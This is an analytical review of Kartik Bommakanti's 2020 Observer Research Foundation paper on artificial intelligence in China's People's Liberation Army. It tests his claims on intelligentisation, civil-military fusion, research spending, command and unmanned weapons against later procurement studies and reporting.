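# Kartik Bommakanti's analysis of artificial intelligence in China's People's Liberation Army

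## The 2020 paper, its author and its main terms

Kartik Bommakanti is a Senior Fellow in the Strategic Studies Programme of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. He works mainly on the military uses of space, but also on emerging technologies and nuclear and conventional coercion in the Indian subcontinent. In February 2020, when he was an Associate Fellow, ORF published his study of how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were adopting artificial intelligence (AI). It was Occasional Paper No. 234, in the series "Eye on China".

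In *A.I. in the Chinese Military* (2020), Bommakanti asks how effectively China will adopt AI for military purposes and what follows for India. He is confident that China's leaders want AI in weapons, networks and command, and that they have the factories, researchers and money to pursue it, while India's own efforts are "modest, if not outrightly negligible". He is much more cautious about results. He writes that how far China will succeed "remains to be seen", and he finds the role of AI in command "unclear and uncertain". The paper therefore answers its question about effectiveness mostly by describing China's intentions and resources. This gap matters because India would need to respond differently to a rival that has succeeded than to one that is still trying.

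### The PLA and the reforms of 2015

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, not the state. Xi Jinping heads it as chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Party's top military body, and the Party insists on "absolute leadership" over the troops.

In 2015 Xi began a large reorganisation of the PLA. He cut the ground forces, replaced the old military regions with five theatre commands, and set up a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. He dissolved that force in April 2024, according to Mulvaney in *The PLA’s New Information Support Force*. A theatre command puts the land, air and naval units in one area under a single operational commander, so that they can fight to one plan. All five cover Chinese territory only, unlike the American combatant commands, which divide up the world.

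Bommakanti gives the number of old military regions as five in his introduction and seven in his chapter on command. The correct number is seven, which Bommakanti and Amjad (2023) also give in *China's Military Modernisation*. They list the new commands as North, South, East, West and Central. The Western Theatre Command is the one that faces India. By their figures, the army shrank from 1.6 million personnel in 2015 to 965,000 in 2020. In 2018 its share of the PLA fell below half for the first time since 1949.

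### Mechanisation, informationisation, intelligentisation

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into three stages. Mechanisation equips armed forces with tanks, trucks, aircraft and warships. Informationisation links these through sensors and digital networks, so that a precision weapon can hit a target that a distant sensor has found. Intelligentisation uses AI to do part of the sensing, deciding and steering of weapons. Some writers use the last term more narrowly. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's ground forces, uses it in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) to mean the PLA's concept of using weapons systems that run on AI. Bommakanti takes it to cover networks, training and command as well.

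Bommakanti traces gradual changes in the official wording through China's defence white papers, the policy statements that Beijing issues every few years. In 1993 the guideline was to win local wars, meaning limited wars typically on China's periphery, with advanced technology. By 2002 the PLA had to win such wars under "modern, especially high-tech conditions". From 2004 the key word was "informationization", and in 2015 the government's aim was still "winning informationised local wars". Xi added AI at the Party Congress of October 2017, when he promised to speed up the development of an intelligent military. Yet in 2019 the leadership still regarded both mechanisation (such as tanks) and informationisation (such as networks) as incomplete, so the PLA was pursuing AI before it had finished the two earlier stages.

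Chinese officials do not seem to agree either on how intelligentisation relates to mechanisation and informationisation. Bommakanti finds it described in their statements as a new stage that follows the other two and helps to develop them "to a higher level", but also as a "composite" of mechanised and informationised warfare. He also cites a definition in which informationisation consists of digitalisation, "networkisation" and intelligentisation, which makes AI one component of the older programme.

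This distinction affects how an outsider should measure the PLA. If AI opens a new stage, one would look for new units, weapons and doctrine. If AI is a component of informationisation, data links and sensors matter as much as algorithms, and an army with poor networks will gain little from good software.

Bommakanti himself concludes that informationisation and intelligentisation are inseparable, because the second develops on the basis of the first. His reasons are technical. Cyber systems already use AI to work better, for instance to detect intrusions faster than a person could, and he quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined AI as the science and engineering of intelligent machines, "especially intelligent computer programmes". This reasoning is sensible, but it does not settle what Chinese planners mean, since two things can depend on each other technically and still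 be separate stages in a plan. Treating informationisation as the basis for AI is even quite close to treating AI as a successor stage, a view he has just found hard to separate out.

The PLA's later goals fit his conclusion fairly well. According to Basis Point Insight's *Meeting China's Militarisation of AI*, its aims for 2027, the centenary of its founding, include integrating mechanised, informatised and intelligentised capabilities, which means planners are not waiting for one stage to end before starting the next.

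### The OODA loop

Chinese strategists expect AI mainly to save time in combat, and they explain this with an American idea. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). A pilot sees an enemy aircraft bank (observe), works out from training and experience what the enemy is attempting (orient), picks a response (decide) and carries it out (act). The response changes the situation, so the pilot has to look again. Both sides go through this cycle at once, and the slower side ends up responding to a situation that has already changed.

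Bommakanti cites You Guangrong, a strategist at China's Academy of Military Sciences, who wrote in 2018 of a cycle of "observation-judgment-decision-action" and expected AI to shorten it. AI can speed up the early steps by combining data from many sensors, and the later ones by proposing or choosing a response. Some Chinese strategists want to go further and make the cycle more "automatic and flexible", with a much smaller human role.

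He also gives a Mandarin version of the loop, *faxian, juece, jihua, xingdong*, and translates it as observation, orientation, decision and action. In ordinary usage, though, the four words mean discover, decide, plan and act. Orientation, the step Boyd emphasized most, has no obvious counterpart among them, although You's "judgment" comes close. PLA writers who borrow the cycle may therefore not have adopted all of Boyd's theory.

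Researchers at the Army Command College in Nanjing have put the loop to more concrete use by building a psychological counterpart to it, which runs from necessity through motivation and behaviour to effect. It models how commanders with different personalities respond to a tactical situation. The researchers hope that simulated commanders will make training more realistic and cheaper. More recent work addresses the step of making sense of information. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), university-affiliated researchers in China are building military language models on top of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The military models take in intelligence from many kinds of sources and produce assessments, recommendations and early warnings for commanders.

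Bommakanti is inconsistent about whether AI gives commanders an accurate picture of the battlefield. He lists coping with the randomness of battle among the unsolved problems for software in unmanned aircraft and submarines, but later writes that AI "helps extract certainty out of uncertainty" and so makes command more effective. The earlier passage is the safer guide, because a system that misreads its sensors will quickly lead a commander to the wrong action.

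### The AI plan of 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for a "new generation" of AI. Under the plan, China was to be highly advanced in AI by 2020. By 2025 it was to lead the world in at least a few AI technologies and be using AI in manufacturing, healthcare and national defence. By 2030 it is to be a global leader and hub across the whole field. Bommakanti sees in the plan a progression from competitive advantage, through new industries, to stronger national security, and he treats it as a strategy that extends from the civilian sector to the military.

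The three dates in the State Council's plan are goals for Chinese AI as a whole, not specifically for the military. The State Council mentioned defence and endorsed civil-military fusion, the policy of drawing on civilian firms and universities for military purposes, but it did not set out what the PLA would do with AI. Meeting the 2025 goal in commercial software, for example, would not show that any PLA brigade on the Indian border had become more capable.

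*The PLA and Intelligentised Warfare*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, gives the PLA's own dates as 2027 for an automated and computerised force and 2035 for a force modern in all spheres. China's five-year plan for 2021–25, which appeared after Bommakanti wrote his paper, included the aim of making the PLA an "intelligent force". This is better evidence of military intent than the 2017 plan, but it is still evidence only of intent.

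### What the evidence consists of

Bommakanti warns that his data are approximations and that most of the figures stop at 2018 because he had no access to later ones. This warning applies most to his spending estimates. He quotes a description of the white papers as a mixture of "policy, propaganda and description", but still uses them as a guide to how Beijing sees the world. That is reasonable for doctrine, but the 2015 and 2019 white papers discuss AI only briefly, so nearly all the military detail has to come from other sources.

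Bommakanti draws on translated Chinese articles, press reports and American analysts, and readers can use his 107 endnotes to see which sources support which claims. He relies on the Chinese texts for much of what he writes about the purposes and difficulties of AI. He cites You Guangrong on the faster decision cycle, the Nanjing researchers on the modelling of commanders, and a notice from the air force equipment department on the air force's search for autonomous drone clusters. His account of China's weaknesses in talent, software and high-end chips relies on excerpts from a Chinese white paper on AI standards, which two analysts translated for an American think tank.

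Seven of the paper's endnotes cite a single December 2017 article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Bommakanti takes from it Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi's prediction of a "profound military revolution", the phrase about developing the earlier stages "to a higher level", and most of his account of the American projects that Chinese experts were watching. The article is useful, but one newspaper piece cannot show what the PLA as a whole believes.

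Bommakanti draws on Elsa Kania, an American specialist on Chinese military innovation, for his discussion of command and human control. Ten endnotes cite her own work, and two more cite a Chinese text that she translated. She is his source for the definition that places intelligentisation inside informationisation, the statement that nothing yet suggests China wants to remove humans from war altogether, and the expectation that intelligent weapons will track and attack under the clear intentions of commanders. Kania works from Chinese military writings, so her account is informed, but Bommakanti is passing on her selection and reading of them. He gives readers little to check her against on the questions where Chinese sources conflict the most.

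Bommakanti also relies on Gregory Allen, another American analyst, for the views of China's political leadership. He takes from Allen the judgement that most Chinese leaders regard greater military use of AI as inevitable, and he takes even Xi's 2018 warning against "external dependence" in key technologies from Allen's report. Kania's main study and Allen's both came from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. For particular weapons, Bommakanti usually relies on the press, including the *South China Morning Post* and *The Diplomat*.

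The evidence is therefore strongest on what Chinese officers and officials have said they want, weaker on what they have built, and weakest on how any of it would perform in war, though none of this makes the paper wrong.

### His related writings

Bommakanti's argument about AI in the PLA rests mainly on this one paper. The Observer Research Foundation's list of his commentaries runs from May 2017 to November 2025 and has nearly fifty entries, none with AI in the title. Many deal with nuclear weapons, defence budgets and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. AI does come up in his longer work on the Chinese military, usually as one technology among several:

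- **February 2019:** a commentary with Harsh V. Pant, under the title "Military reforms have put China’s combat capability way ahead of India’s".
- **March 2019:** an ORF brief with Ameya Kelkar on China's military modernisation, which he cites in the 2020 paper for the PLA's move towards long-distance strikes and quick, low-cost victories.
- **February 2020:** *A.I. in the Chinese Military*.
- **April 2023:** the modernisation paper with Amjad, an update of a 2021 version. It has brief remarks on Chinese investment in AI and on drones in Tibet.
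- **April 2023:** Bommakanti, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging Technologies and India’s Defence Preparedness*, divide the subject among five writers. Bommakanti and Shimona Mohan wrote on networks that link satellites to ground forces, and Antara Vats wrote the section on AI.
- **September 2023:** Bommakanti (2023), in *Beyond Cyber Fires and Ukraine*, examines a possible war between China and India, with AI in support of cyber, electronic and space warfare.
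- **May 2024:** a short piece on the end of the Strategic Support Force and what it means for India, which the Observer Research Foundation published within a month of the change.

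## Civilian technology and research money

Bommakanti expects the PLA to get much of its AI from Chinese companies and universities, because the same technology can serve civilian and military customers. A face-recognition algorithm, for example, can identify people walking into a shop or help a drone spot terrorist activity. He thinks China's large civilian base gives it a big advantage over India. His evidence is one university laboratory, four technology companies, figures on factories and robots, and estimates of research spending.

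### How civil-military fusion changed direction

Bommakanti writes that in the 1990s technology mostly moved from the armed forces to civilian industry. In its 1995 white paper, China credited such transfers with helping "national economic construction". Since then commercial technology has advanced so far that the military now draws on civilian expertise to innovate. In September 2017 Xi said that the army should adopt only civilian technology that contributes directly to "actual combat effectiveness".

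*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a similar history with firmer dates. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began encouraging state arms makers to produce civilian goods, under a policy called civil-military integration. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of his defence policy. Bommakanti uses both names for the current policy, which obscures the change he describes.

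Beijing also wants fusion to push the inefficient state arms companies to improve by making them compete with civilian firms for defence contracts, a purpose he barely discusses. The policy could therefore matter even where civilian firms have no better technology to offer.

### The Tsinghua laboratory and the four companies

Bommakanti's main example of fusion is Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of China's leading technical universities. Tsinghua was setting up a High-End Laboratory for Military Intelligence under the direction of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission. The laboratory was to be the starting point for an "AI superpower strategy", and Bommakanti considers it key to the PLA's fusion plans.

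Bommakanti's source for the laboratory is a June 2018 article by You Zheng, a vice president of Tsinghua. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published Kania's translation as *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). You Zheng was describing his own university's commitment to a national strategy, so he had reason to make the laboratory sound important. The article is good evidence of who sponsored the project, but it appeared too early to show any results.

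Tsinghua has since done AI work for the PLA. McFaul and colleagues found that it won seven AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for a prototype that models the behaviour of several cooperating agents and another for software that generates virtual targets for drones. That number is not exceptional, since Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also a civilian institution, won 15, and Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has long worked for the military, won 33. It is unclear whether the 2018 laboratory had any part in Tsinghua's contracts.

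Bommakanti writes that Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba have invested heavily in AI and work with foreign partners, but he names no product that any of them sold to the PLA. The size of these firms shows what the PLA might be able to use, but not what it buys. He also cites Baidu's collaboration with a group of Silicon Valley companies as a reason that talk of an American-Chinese "AI arms race" may be exaggerated.

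The private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues profile are mostly specialists, such as JOUAV, which makes drones, and PIESAT, which processes satellite data. Private firms are also ahead of state-owned ones in supplying the PLA with tools that use DeepSeek's language models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

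For their study of suppliers, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They classified the notices with Chinese keywords and separately with an OpenAI language model, and a person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition of AI included drones, simulators and data processing as well as machine-learning software. They found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract, then examined the 338 that had won two or more and sorted them by self-reported ownership.

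| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more awards | Disclosed value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. That supports Bommakanti's claim that civilian industry now contributes to the PLA. But state-owned companies took about 63 percent of the disclosed money. The two suppliers with the most contracts were the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with 92, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, with 90. The leading private firm, iFlytek Digital, won 20.

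All three groups won a little over 60 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for. This is limited evidence of fair competition, because the notices list only the three most competitive bids and so leave many losing bids out of the calculation. State arms companies are also still protected from competition for major weapons.

Some of the private firms are close to the state. iFlytek Digital was once a subsidiary of iFlytek, which helped build government surveillance systems, and iFlytek executives were among its owners after the split. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying a complete military system. Its founder had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in it. Tengden seems to have taken expertise from the state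 arms industry and sold it back, so it does not fit well with Bommakanti's picture of technology moving from civilian to military use.

These results cover only the public part of the market. The notices that listed a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. Classified contracts may go to quite different suppliers. The researchers also cannot tell whether fusion policy brought the new firms in. Many of them may instead have grown up with China's technology sector and then begun selling to the military.

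### From factories to military AI

Bommakanti argues that China's large manufacturing sector, which buys many robots, helps Chinese companies apply AI across industries, and that their experience gives the PLA a foundation for military AI. He quotes Junichi Tsujii, who directs an AI research centre in Japan and counts manufacturing technology among Japan's strengths in AI research.

China installed 154,000 industrial robots in 2018, about 32 times as many as India's 4,800. The Chinese figure covers a single year, although Bommakanti's phrase "as of 2018" makes it sound like a running total. China's annual installations had grown about fourteenfold since 2008. In India, manufacturing had not risen above 18 percent of GDP in 30 years, and it fell below 15 percent in the last two fiscal years before Bommakanti wrote.

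The ratio of China's robot installations to India's has hardly changed. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, which was 59 percent of the world total and about 34 times India's figure of almost 10,500. India has risen from eleventh place in Bommakanti's ranking to sixth. Its installations grew by an average of 27 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, but China's more than doubled between 2018 and 2025 from a much higher base.

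Bommakanti's case is weaker when he infers potential strength in AI from robot adoption, because a conventional industrial robot can repeat a programmed movement in surroundings arranged by engineers without learning anything. He accepts this, calling robot adoption "only one indicator" of potential strength in AI and saying that robots able to perceive and learn are much more demanding. He still regards the figures as a reasonable sign of the foundation China can build on.

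His own table of AI adoption gives reason to doubt that robots lead reliably to AI. In the table, taken from the Boston Consulting Group survey *Mind the (AI) Gap*, 85 percent of companies in China were active in AI, against 51 percent in the United States and 39 percent in Japan. Japan came last of the seven countries, even though it is strong in manufacturing and has far more robots per worker than China. The Robot Report, a trade publication, gives recent figures of 446 for Japan and 166 for China.

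The table is also weaker evidence against India than Bommakanti suggests. He finds it "noteworthy" that India "does not even figure" in it, but India is absent because the table covers only the seven countries where BCG surveyed managers (Austria, China, France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the United States). Bommakanti also introduces the table as a record of China's investments in AI, but it gives percentages of companies, not sums of money. The 85 percent figure for China combines the 53 percent of companies that were still running pilots with the 32 percent that had adopted AI.

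China's government is now trying to connect robots and AI more directly. Its Five-Year Plan for 2026–30 aims to turn AI research towards physical applications, with robots as a main driver of growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in the country in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and the electrical and electronics industry was the largest buyer. The link Bommakanti assumed may therefore grow stronger, at least in factories.

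Factories do not remove every bottleneck for the military, though. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on an article by a Chinese general, who listed semiconductors, high-end machine tools and fundamental software among the "critical chokepoints" that China still had to master. Bommakanti had noted China's weakness in chips and software six years earlier.

### What China spends on AI research

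Bommakanti relies on a CSET study for his spending figure. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated that the Chinese government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. They gave this range "very low certainty" and asked readers to take only rough orders of magnitude from it. Bommakanti writes in his main text that China spends "almost US$ 8.5 billion", presenting the top of the range as the estimate.

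The range is wide because China does not publish a budget for AI research. Acharya and Arnold started from the finance ministry's figures for science and technology and estimated what share went to AI. They estimated 1 to 3 percent for basic research, based on grants from China's main science foundation. For applied research and development, they read descriptions of 594 government-funded projects, of which 22 met a strict definition of AI and 85 met a broad one. After adjusting for funding, they estimated a share of 3 to 10 percent.

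Acharya and Arnold had much less information about defence. The ministry reported 832.7 billion yuan of spending on science and technology but itemised only 523.9 billion. They treated the other 308.8 billion as if it were all military, which they thought highly unlikely, and assumed that about 60 percent of it was research and development, which gave 185 billion yuan. They had no evidence of how much of that went to AI, so they applied the civilian proportions of 1 to 10 percent. The result was 1.8 to 19 billion yuan, or $0.3 to $2.7 billion. They cautioned that the true figure could be much lower than the maximum.

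Bommakanti concludes from these numbers that defence AI research receives nine times as much as basic AI research, and that this is "instructive about the priorities" of Beijing. He gets nine by dividing one upper bound by another:

- **Both upper bounds:** $2.7 billion ÷ $0.29 billion, or about 9.
- **Both lower bounds:** $0.3 billion ÷ $0.09 billion, or about 3.
- **Low defence, high basic:** $0.3 billion ÷ $0.29 billion, or about 1.
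- **High defence, low basic:** $2.7 billion ÷ $0.09 billion, or 30.

The data therefore allow any ratio from about one to one to thirty to one. Even a precise ratio would show little about priorities, because Acharya and Arnold assumed the share of defence research that went to AI rather than observing it. The comparison also uses a defence figure that covers all kinds of research and a civilian figure that covers only basic research. Defence spending on AI research is lower than total civilian spending on it at both ends of the range, at $0.3 billion against $1.7 billion and $2.7 billion against $5.7 billion. Acharya and Arnold had warned that their component figures "should not be cited on their own". Bommakanti reprints their table in an appendix, but without the "very low certainty" label on the defence row.

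MIT Technology Review drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same study, stressing that most of the Chinese money seemed to go to non-military research and that the United States might be spending more on military AI. The Pentagon planned to spend about $4 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, well above CSET's highest figure for China. This comparison casts some doubt on Bommakanti's statement that China's state investments in military AI "are believed to dwarf" those of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, although DARPA is only one part of the American effort.

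Later estimates are somewhat closer to his. In 2021 CSET researchers examined PLA contracts and concluded that the Chinese military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more, the South China Morning Post reported. The American security company Recorded Future judged in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded US federal and state funding by early 2025. Private investment in AI companies was still far larger in the United States. Both assessments make heavy Chinese military spending more plausible than it looked in 2019, but they do not support the ratio of nine.

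Bommakanti could not find out how much the Indian government spends on military AI, so he compares China's and India's total research spending instead. His table lists $409.2 billion for China and $50.3 billion for India. He calls this "roughly nine times", but it is closer to eight. The table also lists 3,923 researchers for China and 546 for India, presumably in thousands, which matches his "more than seven times". He suggests that this gap may be the best indicator of the two countries' relative strength in AI, particularly in defence. It shows that China has far more money and people it could assign to AI. But the totals cover every field of research, and two countries with the same totals could put very different amounts into military AI.

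## Command, surveillance and unmanned weapons

Bommakanti expects AI to help Chinese commanders mainly by shortening the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Much of the time in that cycle is spent sorting out what the sensors have found. A headquarters may receive radar tracks, satellite pictures and drone video of the same enemy column, each in a different format and slightly out of date, and staff officers must work out which reports describe the same vehicles. Data-fusion software automatically matches the reports by time, place and type of object, and gives the commander a single estimate of what is there and where it is heading. A missile battery can then receive the target's position sooner.

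Bommakanti thinks command systems could move in steps from "decision-assist" to "decision-enable" and then to platforms that make decisions autonomously. Each step saves time but takes some judgement away from officers. In 2020 this was still an ambition, and he listed getting precise data from many sensors and passing it quickly to weapons as unsolved problems.

The PLA has kept working on AI for command, surveillance and unmanned weapons. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals, the PLA's public invitations to bid, from 2023 and 2024. These show what the PLA wanted to buy, whereas the CSET contract study covered what it bought. The PLA asked for software to match intelligence from several sources by target location, and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most of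 the targeting requests were for finding, locating and tracking objects, which are observing and orienting tasks in the decision cycle. Bommakanti was therefore right about the direction of the PLA's work. But Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any request had led to software that units now use, and many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments.

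### Simulated commanders

Four researchers published the Nanjing study of commanders' personalities in 2019. Bommakanti says they start by mapping the personalities of trained commanders. The model should then reproduce how a cautious officer and an aggressive one might respond differently to the same ambush. The mapped personalities are also used in a genetic algorithm, which generates many versions of a solution, keeps the ones that score best, and combines and alters them to make the next round. Recruits could then practise in a virtual battle against opponents who behave differently from one another.

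Later in his paper, Bommakanti writes that the PLA is working on an "AI-driven replication" of its commanders' conduct in battle. One proposal from one college is weak evidence for that claim, and he mentions no test comparing the simulated officers' decisions with those of real officers.

Other Chinese researchers have larger plans for simulation. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, they want to use it to train troops who have never fought and to produce data for an eventual "command brain". But China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it lacks recent combat data of its own. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) found that some Chinese defence writers distrust data from exercises because exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. A simulated commander built on such data would reflect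 how officers behave in exercises rather than in combat.

### Party control and AI in command

Bommakanti's central argument about command is that the Party's insistence on "absolute leadership" over the PLA encourages centralised control. He argues that this could stop the PLA from using AI well, because fast sensors and autonomous platforms are of little use if people near the fighting must wait for approval from above. He also expects it to limit how far China's leaders rely on machines, since leaders who reserve decisions for themselves are unlikely to hand them to an algorithm.

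This is plausible but hard to test. Light use of AI in Chinese command would fit both effects equally well, and Bommakanti gives no example of an exercise or operation in which central control slowed an AI system down.

He also overlooks that AI could help the Party to centralise. A leader who distrusts his officers may welcome software that lets headquarters see more and direct more units itself. Probasco and colleagues note that decision-support systems can be used this way, and think the PLA may want them partly because it distrusts its officers' decisions. The National Bureau of Asian Research suggests that continued corruption among senior officers could push the leadership to use more AI in command. Some of the PLA's requests would support political control directly. In one, it sought a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, possibly its own personnel, for gambling,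 gaming and the use of software that gets around internet censorship.

Bommakanti's argument therefore works better for weapons that act on their own far from headquarters than for software inside headquarters, because the Party gives up control with the weapons but may gain some with the software.

His more modest statement, that AI's role in Chinese command was unclear and the evidence "conflicting", has held up better. Takagi read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's official newspaper, published in 2023, and found that 132 dealt with intelligentisation. Of these, 40 discussed military decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 influencing how people think and 10 awareness of the battlefield. Some writers expected AI to take over command in three phases. It would first advise commanders, for instance by finding past wars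 that resemble the present one, then draft whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and eventually dominate decisions in battle. Others insisted that humans would remain in charge for the foreseeable future. The PLA does not seem to have settled the question in public.

### The end of the Strategic Support Force

Bommakanti thought AI would probably come under the Strategic Support Force. The force already handled networks, intelligence and surveillance, and had links with universities and private software firms. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Strategic Support Force* said the force relied heavily on civilian help with technologies such as AI.

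Xi disbanded the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024. Dahm (2024) explains in *A Disturbance in the Force* that its space department became the Aerospace Force and its network department became the Cyberspace Force. Xi also created an Information Support Force to run and defend the PLA's networks. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission.

The PLA did not explain the change. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, calls it the only reversal of a Xi-era military reform. He thinks the Strategic Support Force had become an unnecessary layer of management, since its space and cyber units continued to work separately and its headquarters made it harder for the leadership to see what they were doing. The analysts John Costello and Joe McReynolds suggest that the force may have been a temporary home for young space and cyber units, and that corruption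 may have hastened its end. Wuthnow doubts both explanations because Xi had spoken of the force as if he meant it to last, and its final commander, who disappeared for a time in 2023, later returned without facing charges.

Bommakanti was partly right about the function, though not about the organisation. Wuthnow expects the Information Support Force to press for wider use of AI in processing data and supporting decisions. He quotes a PLA senior colonel who wrote that commanders in past wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and 15 percent on operational questions, and who predicted that integrated networks would reverse those shares. Bommakanti describes the same saving of time, but a different force is now responsible for much of it.

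The reorganisation also fits Bommakanti's view that the Party centralises control, because it removed a headquarters between the Central Military Commission and the information forces. The commission may not be able to use its new control well, however. Wuthnow points out that Xi chairs it only part-time and that it has no other members with high-tech expertise.

In 2017 Li Shangfu moved from deputy commander of the Strategic Support Force to the Equipment Development Department, which buys the PLA's weapons. Bommakanti took the move as a sign of how much the military valued AI and other new technologies. Li later became defence minister, and Xi dismissed him in 2023. In May 2026 a military court sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve for taking and offering bribes, according to Xinhua's *Two former Chinese defense ministers handed death sentence with reprieve for graft* (2026).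 Wuthnow dates the offences to Li's time as head of the Equipment Development Department. The PLA may still have cared about AI when it moved him there, but his conviction is a reason to doubt that the department always chose equipment on its merits.

### Weapons without crews

Bommakanti cites Chinese weapons and platforms as examples of military AI, but several of them show only that a vehicle has no crew. An operator can steer an unmanned tank by radio without any AI, while an autonomous tank would have to find its own way or choose some of its own actions.

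The T-59 is an old tank that China has in large numbers and has begun converting to run without a crew. Bommakanti's sources are two 2018 press articles, in *The National Interest* and *The Telegraph*. He suggests that the tank could deliver heavy fire early in a war without putting a crew at risk, or serve as a test bed for equipment intended for newer vehicles. The first use depends only on removing the crew, who would otherwise need thick armour. On the second, he writes only that China is "presumably" finding out how to fit AI into newer vehicles. He does not describe anything the tank does by itself. Elsewhere he cites a 2018 report from a Chinese military website in which technologists admitted that they were struggling to build a combat vehicle that could identify targets and work smoothly with people.

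China was building the Wanshan Marine Test Facility, near the entrance to the South China Sea, to test unmanned vessels for surveillance, reconnaissance and combat. Bommakanti relies on a February 2018 *South China Morning Post* article, in which the naval analyst Collin Koh expected China to use the range partly to develop vessels for export. The facility is evidence of a serious interest in unmanned vessels, but not of how autonomous they would be.

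The same problem affects the most impressive aircraft he discusses, the GJ-11 stealth drone, which he calls the "G-11". He gives it a combat radius of 1,000 km and a ceiling of 18,000 metres, and reports that it was already in service, citing *The Diplomat* and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. These figures do not show whether a person on the ground or software on board controls the aircraft. Bommakanti nevertheless describes many Chinese drones as AI-enabled systems that China obtained by theft. He cites American investigators who found that Chinese spies sought technology for autonomous operation, along with engines, sensors and data links. This makes it more likely that China wanted autonomous drones, but does not show that the GJ-11 was one.

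The missiles Bommakanti describes are closer to AI, but in 2020 they were still plans. He relied on two newspaper articles from August 2016, which were more than three years old when he published. A senior designer, Wang Changqing, promised that China's future cruise missiles would have "a very high level of artificial intelligence and automation". The designers wanted modular missiles that commanders could adapt to the situation. One version would need no instructions after launch, and the other would let a commander change its course or call off the attack. Neither feature requires AI, and many older missiles also guide themselves after launch. AI would matter if the missile could recognise a target it had not been given in advance, or choose between several, but he cites no test of either.

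Bommakanti's best example among the machines is the debris-clearing satellite, which can weigh as little as 10 kg. It has a three-eyed sensor that measures the speed, rotation and shape of a dead spacecraft, and a robotic arm to grab it. The satellite then fires its thrusters to push the spacecraft into the atmosphere, where it burns up. Because the spacecraft is tumbling and cannot cooperate, the satellite has to perceive and respond to something its builders could not fully predict. Bommakanti adds that in wartime the satellite could hide from an enemy's ground-based sensors by staying attached to the debris. His source, a *South China Morning Post* report of April 2019, linked the programme to work on drones, robots and smart weapons. China had launched ten experimental satellites of this kind, but they were not ready for production.

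The clearest case of AI in combat in Bommakanti's paper is ALPHA, an American program that flew an unmanned aircraft in a simulator and beat two veteran American pilots. Chinese experts took note of it.

China has continued to build unmanned systems. At its military parade in September 2025, it showed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade is poor evidence of autonomy for the same reason the T-59 is. Probasco and colleagues do not resolve this question either, because they left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies and found no requests for major weapons systems. Bommakanti was right to expect more unmanned weapons, but this evidence does not prove his stronger claim that AI would make them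 more lethal.

### Facial recognition and surveillance

Facial recognition is clearly AI, and China was already using it when Bommakanti wrote. He cites an Italian think tank's commentary on the use of facial recognition to identify Uighurs in detention camps in Xinjiang. He also cites a *Time* article on the possibility of a weapon that attacks people, without a human decision, because it judges their faces or voices hostile. He mentions military drones that can find a target by sight, bomb it and fly home unaided. His source for these is a *Forbes* article about package-delivery drones, and he does not say that any of the military drones are Chinese.

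In later requests, the PLA often sought facial recognition, mostly for the gates and fences of its own bases. Probasco and colleagues found requests for cameras that could identify people wearing masks, or recognise a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97 percent accuracy. In one notice the PLA asked for storage for at least five million faces and five million vehicles, and in another it asked for equipment that could exchange information with a police network.

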